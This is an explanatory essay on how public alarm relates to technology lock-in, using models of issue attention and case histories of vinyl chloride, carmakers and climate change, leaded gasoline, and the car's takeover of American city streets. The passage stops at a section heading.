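The remedy was also cheap. Relatively few plants made PVC, and steam could remove 99% of the vinyl chloride left in the plastic. The industry had predicted that a 1 ppm limit would lead to losses of up to $90 billion and two million jobs, but a later analysis put the cost at $278 million, and production kept growing. PVC was well on its way to becoming indispensable, yet making it more safely was easy. Even so, Britain responded to the same evidence with only a code of practice, which recommended 25 ppm.

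### How attention rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In the first stage of his "issue-attention cycle", experts may know about a problem but the public does not. A dramatic event then alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and interest declines. The problem then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

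Downs thought that conditions were often worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards. He expected the cycle mainly where a problem hurts a minority, while the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful few. Many locked-in technologies fit that description. His account also suggests that alarm should fade sooner when reversal is expensive, because people lose interest when they learn how much it would cost. But he pointed out that agencies created at the height of attention tend to outlast it. They can then help with the next problem, as OSHA did in the vinyl chloride case.

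The political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up some problems and not others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three "streams" that run largely independently: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, changes of government and the national mood. A "policy window" opens when a crisis or a political change allows someone to join the three, and it may soon close. In 1974 the deaths in Louisville were the problem. The policy was ready, since Dow's toxicologists had recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961, and the political conditions were favourable. However, a policy window can open long after lock-in, when a technology has already become very expensive to change.

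In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy stays the same for long periods and then changes abruptly. They argued that small groups of officials, legislators and industry experts usually run a policy area among themselves, helped by a favourable public image of whatever they oversee. If that image worsens, critics can take the issue to other committees, the courts or the president. Each new forum brings more attention, which attracts more critics, so change can be sudden. They called this "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology.

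Downs thought that most alarms fade with the problem largely unsolved, while Baumgartner and Jones thought that even a short burst of attention could leave behind new institutions that shape policy for decades. Both can happen with the same issue, so a fall in news coverage does not reliably show whether an alarm has failed.

### The five phases of an issue

Penna and Geels (2014), in *Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)*, combine ideas like these with research on innovation. Their Dialectic Issue LifeCycle model follows a problem and the industry responsible for it at the same time. "Dialectic" refers to the struggle between the two sides. The model has five phases:

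1. **Emergence.** Activists or scientists raise a concern. Companies ignore it or play it down.
2. **Rising public concern.** A social movement forms, and politicians respond with committees and other symbolic gestures. Companies form a united front, dispute the claims and make at most small technical improvements.
3. **Political debate.** Legislators hold formal hearings. Companies promise voluntary action and call radical alternatives unworkable, while privately exploring them in case they lose.
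4. **Substantive policy.** The issue reaches national leaders, who may pass laws that change the economics of the industry. Companies fight the rules, but some invest seriously in alternatives and the united front starts to crack.
5. **Reorientation.** Ordinary customers want the alternative, or regulation makes it profitable, and companies rebuild their business around it.

In the model, companies actively defend lock-in. In the early phases, their factories, skills and beliefs are tied to the existing product, and they face only political pressure. They change course when the problem begins to affect their sales and costs. The two researchers had applied the model to air pollution and car safety before turning to climate change.

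### Measuring alarm about climate change

To measure public attention, Penna and Geels counted articles in four national newspapers with "climate change", "global warming" or "greenhouse effect" in the headline. They searched for the same terms in the *Congressional Record*, which prints debates and bills, and in the *Federal Register*, which prints agencies' rules and presidential orders. They used the trade journal *Automotive News* to measure the industry's attention. They measured technical work by the share of patents at General Motors, Ford and Chrysler that concerned alternatives such as electric cars, and dated each patent by its first filing.

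Penna and Geels then tested each series for "structural breaks", dates when its pattern changes. The test splits the series at every plausible date, compares the pattern before and after, and picks the date with the largest difference. Because it tries many dates, it requires a larger difference than a test of one date chosen in advance. Public attention had clear breaks in 1986–1988 and 2005–2007, and congressional attention had them in 1984–1989, 1992–1997 and 2006–2007. A break cannot show what caused the change, so they matched the dates with events and wrote a detailed history of five periods.

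Climate change hardly troubled carmakers before 1988. That year the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to the Senate, and newspapers widely reported his testimony. Politicians proposed several bills, but all failed. In 1989 the big three carmakers, their trade association and forty other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which attacked the science.

California moved faster than the model predicts, though for a different reason, mainly to reduce smog. In 1990 it ordered large carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales by 1998 and 10% by 2003. General Motors had just shown off a battery-powered car to improve its reputation, and its plan to sell the car convinced California that the technology was ready. The carmakers lobbied hard against the order, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002.

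Ford left the Global Climate Coalition in 1999, and General Motors and Chrysler followed in 2000. They now accepted that climate change was a problem but still opposed regulation. Newspaper attention reached its peak in 2007, after Hurricane Katrina, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a new report from the UN's climate panel, then dropped during the financial crisis. Penna and Geels graded the pressure on carmakers from each group:

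| Period | Activists and scientists | Public | Federal policymakers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1988 | Weak | None | None | None |
| 1988–1997 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| 1997–2005 | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| 2005–2009 | Very strong | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| 2009–2012 | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

Public and activist pressure fell after 2009, and federal pressure had fallen earlier, when President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol on emissions. An issue can therefore stall or go backwards. Penna and Geels placed the car industry in phase 3 by 2005 and at "phase 3½" in both of the periods that followed. Carmakers were patenting every kind of alternative, but hybrid and electric cars still made up only 2 to 3% of sales.

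Weak pressure was only part of the reason. The industry's enthusiasm had moved from batteries to fuel cells and back, with hybrids and biofuels in between, and no company wanted to bet on the wrong technology. DaimlerChrysler once aimed to sell 100,000 fuel-cell cars by 2006. Penna and Geels concluded that an industry will not leave phase 3 until it settles on one main solution. If they are right, having several possible substitutes can delay change almost as much as having none.

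Federal pressure was strongest after public attention had peaked. This does not fit well with a model in which rising concern pushes politicians to act, but a lawsuit and the car industry's financial crisis explain the timing. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The case began with a 1999 petition from environmental groups and did not depend on public attention. Two years after the ruling, General Motors and Chrysler needed a government rescue and were in no position to resist when the Obama administration tightened standards for fuel economy and emissions.

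The half-phase is also a reason for caution about the model. If an issue can pause between phases, skip ahead in one state or slip backwards, the model fits almost any history. It is good for identifying what to look for, but it can't predict how long a phase will last.

Article counts are an imperfect measure of alarm because a headline attacking climate science counts the same as one warning of disaster, and a short item counts the same as a long investigation. Congressional records reflect legislators' concerns, which lobbying may influence as much as public worry does. Polls measure public worry more directly, but pollsters seldom ask about a subject until it is already in the news. An estimate of when alarm began is more reliable when several measures change at about the same time.

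Alarm about climate change could date from 1986–1988 or from 2005–2007, and the choice changes the alarm lag by almost twenty years. The earlier date fits the definition of public alarm better, because by then concern had spread from scientists to newspapers and Senate hearings. The later surge was much bigger, but it was a revival of the kind Downs described.

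## Leaded gasoline: public alarm before the fuel spread, and again fifty years later

Leaded gasoline alarmed the public twice. The first alarm came in 1924, less than two years after the fuel went on sale. Motorists could easily have done without it then, but the authorities let it back on sale. After the second alarm, more than forty years later, the authorities phased the fuel out, even though removing the lead now meant changing cars, refineries and filling stations across the United States.

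### Warnings before the first sale

Engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early in the cylinder, stopped carmakers from building engines with higher compression, which get more power from the same fuel. From 1916, General Motors (GM) researchers under the company's research chief, Charles Kettering, looked for an additive that would prevent it. On 9 December 1921 they found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline worked. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, they had found other additives, including a technically better one, but a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who led the work, estimated that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make about $36 million a year.

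Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and scientists objected before leaded gasoline went on sale. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman whether anyone had considered the danger. Midgley replied that GM had given it very serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". GM put the fuel on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that avoided the word "lead". The next year it formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to market the additive.

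Experts foresaw the harm from adding lead to gasoline before the fuel went on sale. Collingridge listed lead in gasoline among the effects of the car that nobody could have foreseen in 1908, which is fair to the carmakers of that time.

### The Bayway deaths and the first alarm

Making the pure additive was far more dangerous than burning it in diluted form. At least seven workers had died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey by the autumn of 1924, but nobody outside the companies connected the deaths. Then, in late October, men at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within a week. The county medical examiner called in the district attorney, and by 27 October the story was on front pages around the world.

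Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told reporters what the poison was. He had turned down an offer to study it for GM because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow. At first he warned that a single faulty car could poison people all along Fifth Avenue. He was wrong because he relied on what GM had told him in 1922, that cars would carry the pure additive in a second tank. Refiners instead diluted it about a thousand times. Within days he corrected himself and said the real threat was slow poisoning from lead dust.

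On 30 October Midgley held a press conference, poured a liquid over his hands to show that the additive was safe, and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

In *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Kovarik (1994) counted 124 articles on the dispute in seven New York newspapers between October 1924 and January 1926. Three coders measured how much of the text came from each kind of source. The *Times* took 36% of its material from industry and 17% from university scientists, while the *World* took 26% from industry and 42% from the scientists. Kovarik found mostly careful reporting, although he had expected to confirm the claim in industry memoirs that the coverage was hysterical. His count covers only one city, just across the harbour from the refinery. The bans are better evidence that concern had spread beyond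 experts, and because they stopped sales to motorists, they show that people feared the fuel as well as the factories.

Cumming called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, argued that a factory could control its dust but nobody could control a whole country. Frank Howard of Standard Oil, who closed the industry's case, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether industry should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. The conference ended after less than seven hours. The Ethyl Corporation then suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The makers could withdraw the fuel for months without stopping the country's cars, which is good evidence that its adoption was still easy to reverse.

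### How the first alarm ended

The committee had only seven months. It examined 252 garage hands, filling station attendants, drivers and factory workers, and found changes in some men's blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe, it relied on an engine test by the Ethyl Corporation in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Kovarik points out that the test was flawed because lead collects in an engine only at first, and after that it leaves through the exhaust.

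One committee member used these figures to make a "very tentative" estimate that traffic would put 0.02 micrograms of lead in each cubic metre of air. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) reports that more than 2 micrograms was common in American cities by the early 1970s. Traffic growth explains part of this hundredfold difference, but the committee had been asked about general use, so its task included anticipating that growth.

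Howell, Chesney and colleagues (1926) delivered the *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* on 17 January. They saw no good grounds for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. They also warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service let the investigation lapse and suggested a maximum amount of additive per gallon. Ethyl agreed to the limit, but the government never wrote the regulations. Newspapers had largely lost interest after the conference, and the few articles on the findings were reassuring.

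The industry's strongest argument was that it had no alternative to lead, but it knew that gasoline could also be blended with alcohol or benzol, a coal product. In April 1925 Midgley told fellow chemists that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available". Yet in October 1921 he had driven from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30% alcohol, and praised the fuel when he got there. About two dozen other industrial countries used alcohol blends. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzol blends prevented knock as well as Ethyl or better. Standard's own benzol blend was selling so well around Baltimore and Washington that the company couldn't replace it.

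So the claim was false, but the substitutes had drawbacks. Benzol consists mainly of benzene, which later turned out to cause cancer. Alcohol was safer, but its price was uncertain. Midgley put alcohol made from farm waste at $2 a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company reported 10 to 20 cents for alcohol in general. A 20% blend would therefore have needed 2 to 40 cents' worth of alcohol per gallon, less the price of the gasoline it replaced, compared with a penny's worth of lead. The conference organisers dropped a planned discussion of alternatives at the last minute, so nobody settled in public whether alcohol was affordable.

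Some of the reassurance came from people with hidden interests. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom the Ethyl Corporation was paying as a consultant, wrote the unsigned 1925 editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that Rosner compares with the *Lancet* commentary on talc. In it he vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline as far as public health was concerned. The European Environment Agency quotes a private letter he wrote a week before the conference. In the letter he agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Readers of the editorial didn't know about his conflict of interest and so could not allow for it, though it is impossible to say how many of them he persuaded.

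For the next forty years the industry paid for almost all the research on leaded gasoline. Most of it came from Robert Kehoe, who was Ethyl's medical director and ran a university laboratory that Ethyl, GM and DuPont had paid to set up. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was normal. Critics objected that everyone at the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe then found lead in farmers outside Mexico City and took this as proof that lead in the body was natural. But the farmers had been exposed to lead too, so he still had no unexposed group for comparison.

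Kehoe believed that lead did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults. US health authorities now act when a child's level reaches 3.5 (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025, *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*).

### Henderson's forecast and the spread of the fuel

In the spring of 1925 Henderson predicted that if sales continued, conditions would worsen so gradually, and lead poisoning would develop so insidiously, that almost every car would be burning leaded fuel "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, dates these words to a speech on 21 April, while the European Environment Agency places them at the Washington conference a month later.

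Henderson was right that leaded gasoline would spread. By 1937 at least 70% of American gasoline contained lead, and Sunoco was the only major brand without it. Ethyl's advertisements claimed 90%. Kovarik gives 90% for 1930 to 1976, which looks too high for the early 1930s but about right for the decades after the Second World War. Mielke considers Henderson's prediction fulfilled by 1950.

Ethyl made it hard for rivals to compete by refusing to supply wholesalers who cut prices or sold fuels containing alcohol or benzene. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded gasoline, on the ground that it was entirely safe. Farmers and businessmen backed an alcohol blend called Agrol, which 2,000 filling stations sold at the same price as leaded fuel, but it cost dealers an extra penny to handle and its plant had closed by 1939. According to the U.S. Supreme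 Court's *Ethyl Gasoline Corp. v. United States* (1940), Ethyl by then licensed its additive to nearly all of the country's leading gasoline makers. Ethyl lost that antitrust case and had to supply any customer who met basic technical standards. The ruling reduced Ethyl's power over dealers but made lead easier to buy.

Judging by these signs, lock-in occurred between about 1937 and 1940. Refiners had come to depend on lead for their anti-knock ratings, and the most visible alternative was no longer sold.

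Henderson was also right that the poisoning would be hard to notice. He told the conference that 999 doctors out of 1,000 would miss a mild case in someone who had inhaled the lead. A US survey in 1976–1980 found that nearly 80% of young children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level that usually causes no obvious symptoms.

His forecast about the public was only half right. The public was already alarmed when he spoke, and the *New York Times* reported his speech. He did not foresee that official reassurance would end the alarm, or that almost everyone would then forget it. A lawyer involved in the 1974 lawsuits told Kovarik that none of the attorneys had heard of the 1920s dispute. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the *Times* called the law the first of its kind, though it had covered similar bans sixty years earlier.

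This one correct forecast doesn't show that experts can usually see so far ahead. Historians quote Henderson because he turned out to be right, and his first statement to the press had been badly wrong. But his forecast rested on things people already knew in 1925: lead builds up in the body, exhaust would spread it wherever cars went, and the companies had billions of dollars to gain.

### The second alarm

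The challenge to Kehoe came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. Patterson was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from everyday life kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory and began to measure the contamination. He used dated slices of Greenland ice cores to trace how lead in the atmosphere had risen. In 1965 he argued in a medical journal that people carried far more lead than their ancestors had, and that the levels Kehoe called "normal" were merely typical of a polluted world. Kehoe reviewed the article and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it.

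Both men testified in June 1966 at Edmund Muskie's Senate hearings on air pollution. Kehoe said there was no evidence of danger. Patterson attacked the Public Health Service for relying on the industry's data. He lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and members of his university's governing board pressed for him to be fired.

Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and the new EPA took on leaded gasoline. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the agency's first health-based rule on the fuel, were both in their first full-time jobs. They recall that few colleagues expected them to succeed, and that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job. As participants, they are naturally proud of their work, but they openly acknowledge that some of the early evidence was weak.

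The EPA's first proposal, published on 23 February 1972, aimed to keep lead in city air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre. It relied on an equation linking lead in air to lead in blood. At public hearings critics pointed out that the equation ignored other sources of lead, and independent scientists agreed. So in its second version the EPA stressed the lead that settled in dirt and dust near busy roads, where small children swallowed it, and aimed to cut total emissions instead of meeting a target for air. Bridbord and Hanson also avoided relying on Patterson's work. They thought it was probably right, but feared that a successful attack on one prominent scientist would bring down the whole rule.

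Other parts of the government opposed the rule. The health department said there was no firm evidence that lead from gasoline harmed the general public, and many specialists worried that the rule would distract attention from lead paint. Then the Arab oil embargo of October 1973 caused fuel shortages. The EPA estimated that removing lead would use an extra 30,000 barrels of crude oil a day, while an industry advertisement in the *New York Times* put the figure at a million.

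An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had meanwhile asked a court to force a decision. The court gave the EPA 30 days to decide, and the agency issued the rule on 6 December 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued. A three-judge appeals panel set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full court restored it on 19 March 1976. The court held that the Clean Air Act was a precautionary law, so the EPA could act without first proving that anyone had been harmed.

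The best-known evidence of harm to children came after that ruling. Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, because lead in teeth reflects past exposure while lead in blood reflects mainly recent exposure. They reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, after allowing for social background. The loss averaged about five IQ points. A shift of that size across a whole population roughly doubles the number of severely handicapped children and halves the number of exceptionally gifted ones.

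Needleman co-wrote the European Environment Agency's history of leaded gasoline, so he was describing his own work there. But an EPA scientific panel dismissed a charge that he had manipulated his data, and a later federal inquiry, which lawyers for Ethyl had suggested, also cleared him. His results could not have caused the 1973 rule, but they helped defend it and justify stricter limits.

### Catalytic converters

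By then most of the car industry no longer needed lead. The Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM proposed to meet the limits with catalytic converters, devices in the exhaust system that use platinum to help turn these pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the platinum and stops it working, so cars with converters need unleaded fuel. GM had worked on converters for at least four years when it sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit them to new models.

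The announcement split the industries that had defended lead since the 1920s. The split resembles the fourth phase in Penna and Geels's model, when companies' united front begins to weaken, except that the pressure came from legislators who were mainly worried about smog. The device that reduced smog happened to be incompatible with lead.

The EPA therefore issued a separate rule requiring filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline for the new cars, which arrived in the 1975 model year. Opponents said this made the health rule unnecessary, because leaded fuel would disappear as old cars wore out. Bridbord and Hanson replied that this would take too long, and that someone might invent a converter that tolerated lead. They were right about the delay, since 40% of the gasoline sold in the United States was still leaded ten years after the new cars appeared. The EPA then cut the permitted lead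 from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986.

Converters mattered just as much in Europe. In Britain, a campaign over children's health persuaded the government in April 1983 to seek lead-free gasoline across the European Community. The European Commission first reacted negatively, but West Germany backed the proposal. It was alarmed about dying forests and wanted converters to reduce the nitrogen oxides that were partly to blame. A 1985 directive made unleaded gasoline available throughout the Community by October 1989. Nigel Haigh, who wrote the European Environment Agency's summary of the episode, called it "pure chance" that the two concerns coincided.

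### Phase-out and what remains

The United States banned the last leaded gasoline for road vehicles on 1 January 1996, and the European Union banned most of it in 2000. Other countries phased it out at very different speeds. Wilson and Horrocks (2008) found in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for controlling other environmental pollutants* that New Zealand, for example, began its phase-down 14 years after the EPA's first moves. Algeria was the last country to stop using leaded gasoline, in 2021.

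The costs were much lower than the industry had predicted. Companies told the EPA that its rule endangered as many as 50 refineries, but only one closed, a small, old one, supposedly because of the rule. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health care savings were more than ten times the cost of switching to other ways of preventing knock.

Lead used in US gasoline dropped by about half between 1976 and 1980, and average blood lead fell by 37%. The average for American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers were also removing lead from paint and food cans, so gasoline does not explain the whole decline.

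Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, reviewed studies from six continents and found that blood lead fell as countries removed lead from gasoline. Some exceptions support the connection. In Mumbai, the lead in each litre roughly halved between 1985 and 1995, but people burned about twice as much gasoline, and blood lead hardly changed. But in Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead content of gasoline stayed the same, so other sources or better measurement must have played a part.

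Aviation is the main surviving use of leaded gasoline. The US ban of 1996 exempted aircraft, along with racing cars, farm machinery and boats. In 2022 small planes with piston engines were still burning leaded fuel, according to Angrand and colleagues.

The pollution has also outlasted leaded gasoline, which itself took decades to phase out. Cars put more than nine million tonnes of lead into the environment. Much of it remains in the soil, and reversing the contamination may take centuries. Wind and traffic stir the lead back into the air, and Chen and colleagues report that old gasoline lead still makes up about 30 to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles.

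### The two alarm lags

The first alarm clearly dates from October 1924, but the second is harder to date. Its earliest strong sign is the Senate hearings of 1966, though much of the pressure behind the Clean Air Act concerned air pollution in general. By 1972 there were public hearings specifically on lead in gasoline. A range of 1966 to 1972 covers both possibilities.

| | First alarm | Second alarm |
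|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1922 | 1922 |
| Public alarm | 1924 | 1966–1972 |
| Lock-in | 1937–1940 | 1937–1940 |
| Alarm lag | −16 to −13 years | +26 to +35 years |

The evidence delay was about minus one year, because the first warning came before the launch in 1923. For the first alarm, the alarm delay was two years and the time from launch to lock-in was 14 to 17 years. The lag was therefore −16 to −13 years (−1 + 2 − 17 = −16 and −1 + 2 − 14 = −13). For the second alarm, the alarm delay was 44 to 50 years and the other figures are the same. Ignorance of how much lead people were absorbing explains some of that delay, but ignorance of lead's dangers explains none of it.

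The public had at least thirteen years before lock-in and did not use them. In 1925 the Public Health Service could call a conference and appoint a committee, but Bridbord and Hanson note that no federal agency before 1970 had clear authority to protect the public from environmental hazards. Downs thought that agencies created during an alarm keep working after attention fades. The first alarm produced no such agency, so when newspapers stopped covering the issue, nobody had the job of checking whether the committee's fears were coming true. In the 1970s the EPA had that authority, independent scientists had their own data, and the carmakers wanted unleaded fuel. These advantages made up for the much higher cost of reversal.

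The dates change if the two alarms concerned different harms. In 1924 people feared madness and ordinary lead poisoning, while by the 1970s the main worry was damage to children who seemed healthy. Clark and Henderson had warned about slow poisoning of the public, but not specifically about children's intelligence. If harm to children's intelligence is counted separately, public alarm about it came only in the later period.

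## Cars in cities: how rules and roads fixed the car's place

Unlike leaded gasoline, which spread after the public had stopped thinking about it, cars took over American city streets while people were still angry about them. In the 1910s and 1920s, most judges, police chiefs and newspapers sided with pedestrians against drivers. The pedestrians lost anyway, and cities then rebuilt in ways that made the result very hard to undo.

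### A street open to everyone

Americans had registered 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900. By 1916 they had 3.4 million passenger cars, according to *Putting the Car Before the Horse* (Gordon, 2024). Drivers entered streets where people legally walked wherever they liked, sold goods from carts and let their children play. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians cross at crosswalks or at right angles. Speed limits were meant for horse traffic, and in 1906 half the states set their city limit at ten miles per hour or less.

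These customs threatened the car because buyers were paying in large part for speed. Norton (2007) observes in *Street Rivals*, a history of jaywalking, that anyone who used a car as its makers intended was misusing the street.

Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch* reports that half of the pedestrians were children under 16. City safety campaigns used parade floats that depicted cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children. Letter writers to the *St. Louis Star* called for an "antiautomobile league".

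People could see this harm without a microscope or a survey of workers. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* recounts that in 1913 New York's highest court called it "common knowledge" that cars could be a serious danger. The evidence delay was therefore close to zero. Public alarm is harder to date because it grew with the number of deaths, but it was plain by 1920 and had reached the ballot by 1923.

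### The Cincinnati vote

The most ambitious proposal came from Cincinnati, where in 1923 some 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. A governor would work on every street at all hours, without relying on police to catch offenders as a speed limit did.

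The city voted on 6 November. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* gives the result as 14,012 in favour and 92,427 against, or 13% support. A newspaper of the day rounded the 6.6 to 1 defeat to 7 to 1.

So three times as many people had signed the petition as voted yes. Signing a petition is easy, and some of the signers may not have been able to vote. Others probably changed their minds during the campaign, in which opponents spent $7,365.50 and supporters $1,392.66. All of the supporters' money came from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opposition extended beyond car dealers to include the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council.

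Opponents of governors also had some good arguments. A driver could still speed by coasting downhill in neutral. Visitors would have to fit a governor before entering the city, which might keep them away. A state or national rule for manufacturers would have largely removed this second problem, which arose only because one city was acting alone. Governors still had support after the vote. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them, though the average limit they suggested was about 35 miles per hour.

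### How pedestrians came to take the blame

The vote frightened the car industry even though it had won. Dealers, manufacturers and motoring clubs, who called themselves "motordom", concluded that they had to change what people thought a street was for. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had argued since 1920 that people should accept that streets were for vehicles. He warned that bad publicity over deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions".

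Laws alone had not persuaded pedestrians to stop jaywalking. Bunk's *Peter Norton* says that Kansas City began arresting jaywalkers in 1912. A safety expert there later reported that women had hit policemen with their parasols, and the police eased off. Ridicule worked better than arrests. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. When New York's police commissioner used the word in 1915 for anyone who crossed in mid-block, the *New York Times* called the word "truly shocking".

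City safety campaigns made it ordinary to reprimand pedestrians for how they crossed the street. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted at careless pedestrians through a megaphone. San Francisco's 1920 campaign pulled people into mock courtrooms on the street. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards saying that cutting corners had been fine in the days of horses but was now dangerous. One Michigan couple collected about 15 of these cards by crossing everywhere but the crosswalks.

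The industry also tried to change how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, sent newspapers blank accident forms. Reporters filled them in, and the chamber decided who was to blame and sent back its statistics. George Graham, who ran the plan, announced before the first forms came in that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. Norton found 119 articles in five big newspapers that used "jaywalker" or a related word in all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone.

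That count shows a change in vocabulary, and the industry's plan was only one possible cause. Safety campaigns were also spreading the term, and in a city full of drivers a newspaper might favour cars because its readers did. Norton admits that nobody can prove a link between car advertising and the editorial line of the *Los Angeles Times*. But in November 1924 Bruce Cobb, the magistrate of New York's traffic court, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents, and he thought much of this might be "a smoke screen".

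### The Los Angeles code

Los Angeles turned the new attitude into law. In 1922 the city's car interests formed a traffic commission with other groups, including the electric railways, and made Studebaker's leading salesman in the region its president. Two years later the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old Harvard doctoral student, to write a traffic code. The city council adopted it in November 1924, and it took effect in January 1925. Pedestrians downtown had to stay in the crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to stop traffic, but the *Los Angeles Times* noted that nobody tried this because they didn't trust drivers to stop.

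The Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it explained the code to the public. Every radio station in the city broadcast talks on it each night for a week. The police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and most people hurried back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Not fining people also had a legal advantage, because judges who saw no jaywalking cases could not rule that pedestrians still had their old rights. By the following winter the police were making arrests.

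Other cities copied the code. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, held national conferences on street safety in 1924 and 1926 that recommended a model vehicle code. Car interests used his department's backing to promote the Los Angeles methods. Many traffic engineers had blamed motorists for congestion, but by 1930 engineers were trying to keep cars moving, either by restricting everyone else or by rebuilding the streets.

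### How cities came to depend on cars

A city council could still have repealed a jaywalking law in 1930 at almost no cost. Rebuilding made the decision expensive to reverse.

Streetcars were the main alternative, and Gordon puts their peak at 14.5 billion passengers in 1917. They ran on fixed tracks in the same streets as cars, so they couldn't steer around traffic jams. As more people drove, streetcars became slower, lost passengers and had less money for frequent service, which gave the remaining passengers a reason to buy a car. The effect was stronger than in Arthur's model, because each car sold also made streetcar service worse. Many cities eventually tore up the rails.

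Suburbs and parking rules then spread homes and workplaces apart. A streetcar or bus needs many people within walking distance of each stop, and a suburb of detached houses has few. Zoning codes commonly required new shops, offices and flats to provide parking, which took up land and made walking distances longer. The cost of the parking was hidden in rents and prices, so people who didn't drive helped pay for it. Someone who wanted to live without a car now needed the whole district to change.

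The Second World War was a rough test of how dependent the United States had become on cars. The government rationed gasoline and tyres and lowered speed limits, and many drivers left for military service. Traffic deaths fell by 40%, from 39,969 in 1941 to 23,823 in 1943, according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*. Americans accepted the restrictions because of the war and would hardly have done so in peacetime. Even so, the economy kept running with much less private driving.

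That soon became much harder. The number of motor vehicles rose from 31 million just after the war to 90 million in the mid-1960s, and the length of paved road almost doubled. In 1956 Congress committed $25 billion to 41,000 miles of interstate highway, then the largest public works project in American history. A commitment of that size is a clear sign that the car's place in American cities was locked in. This happened between about 1945 and 1956, although older and denser cities such as New York kept more of their alternatives to the car.

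### Did people simply want cars?

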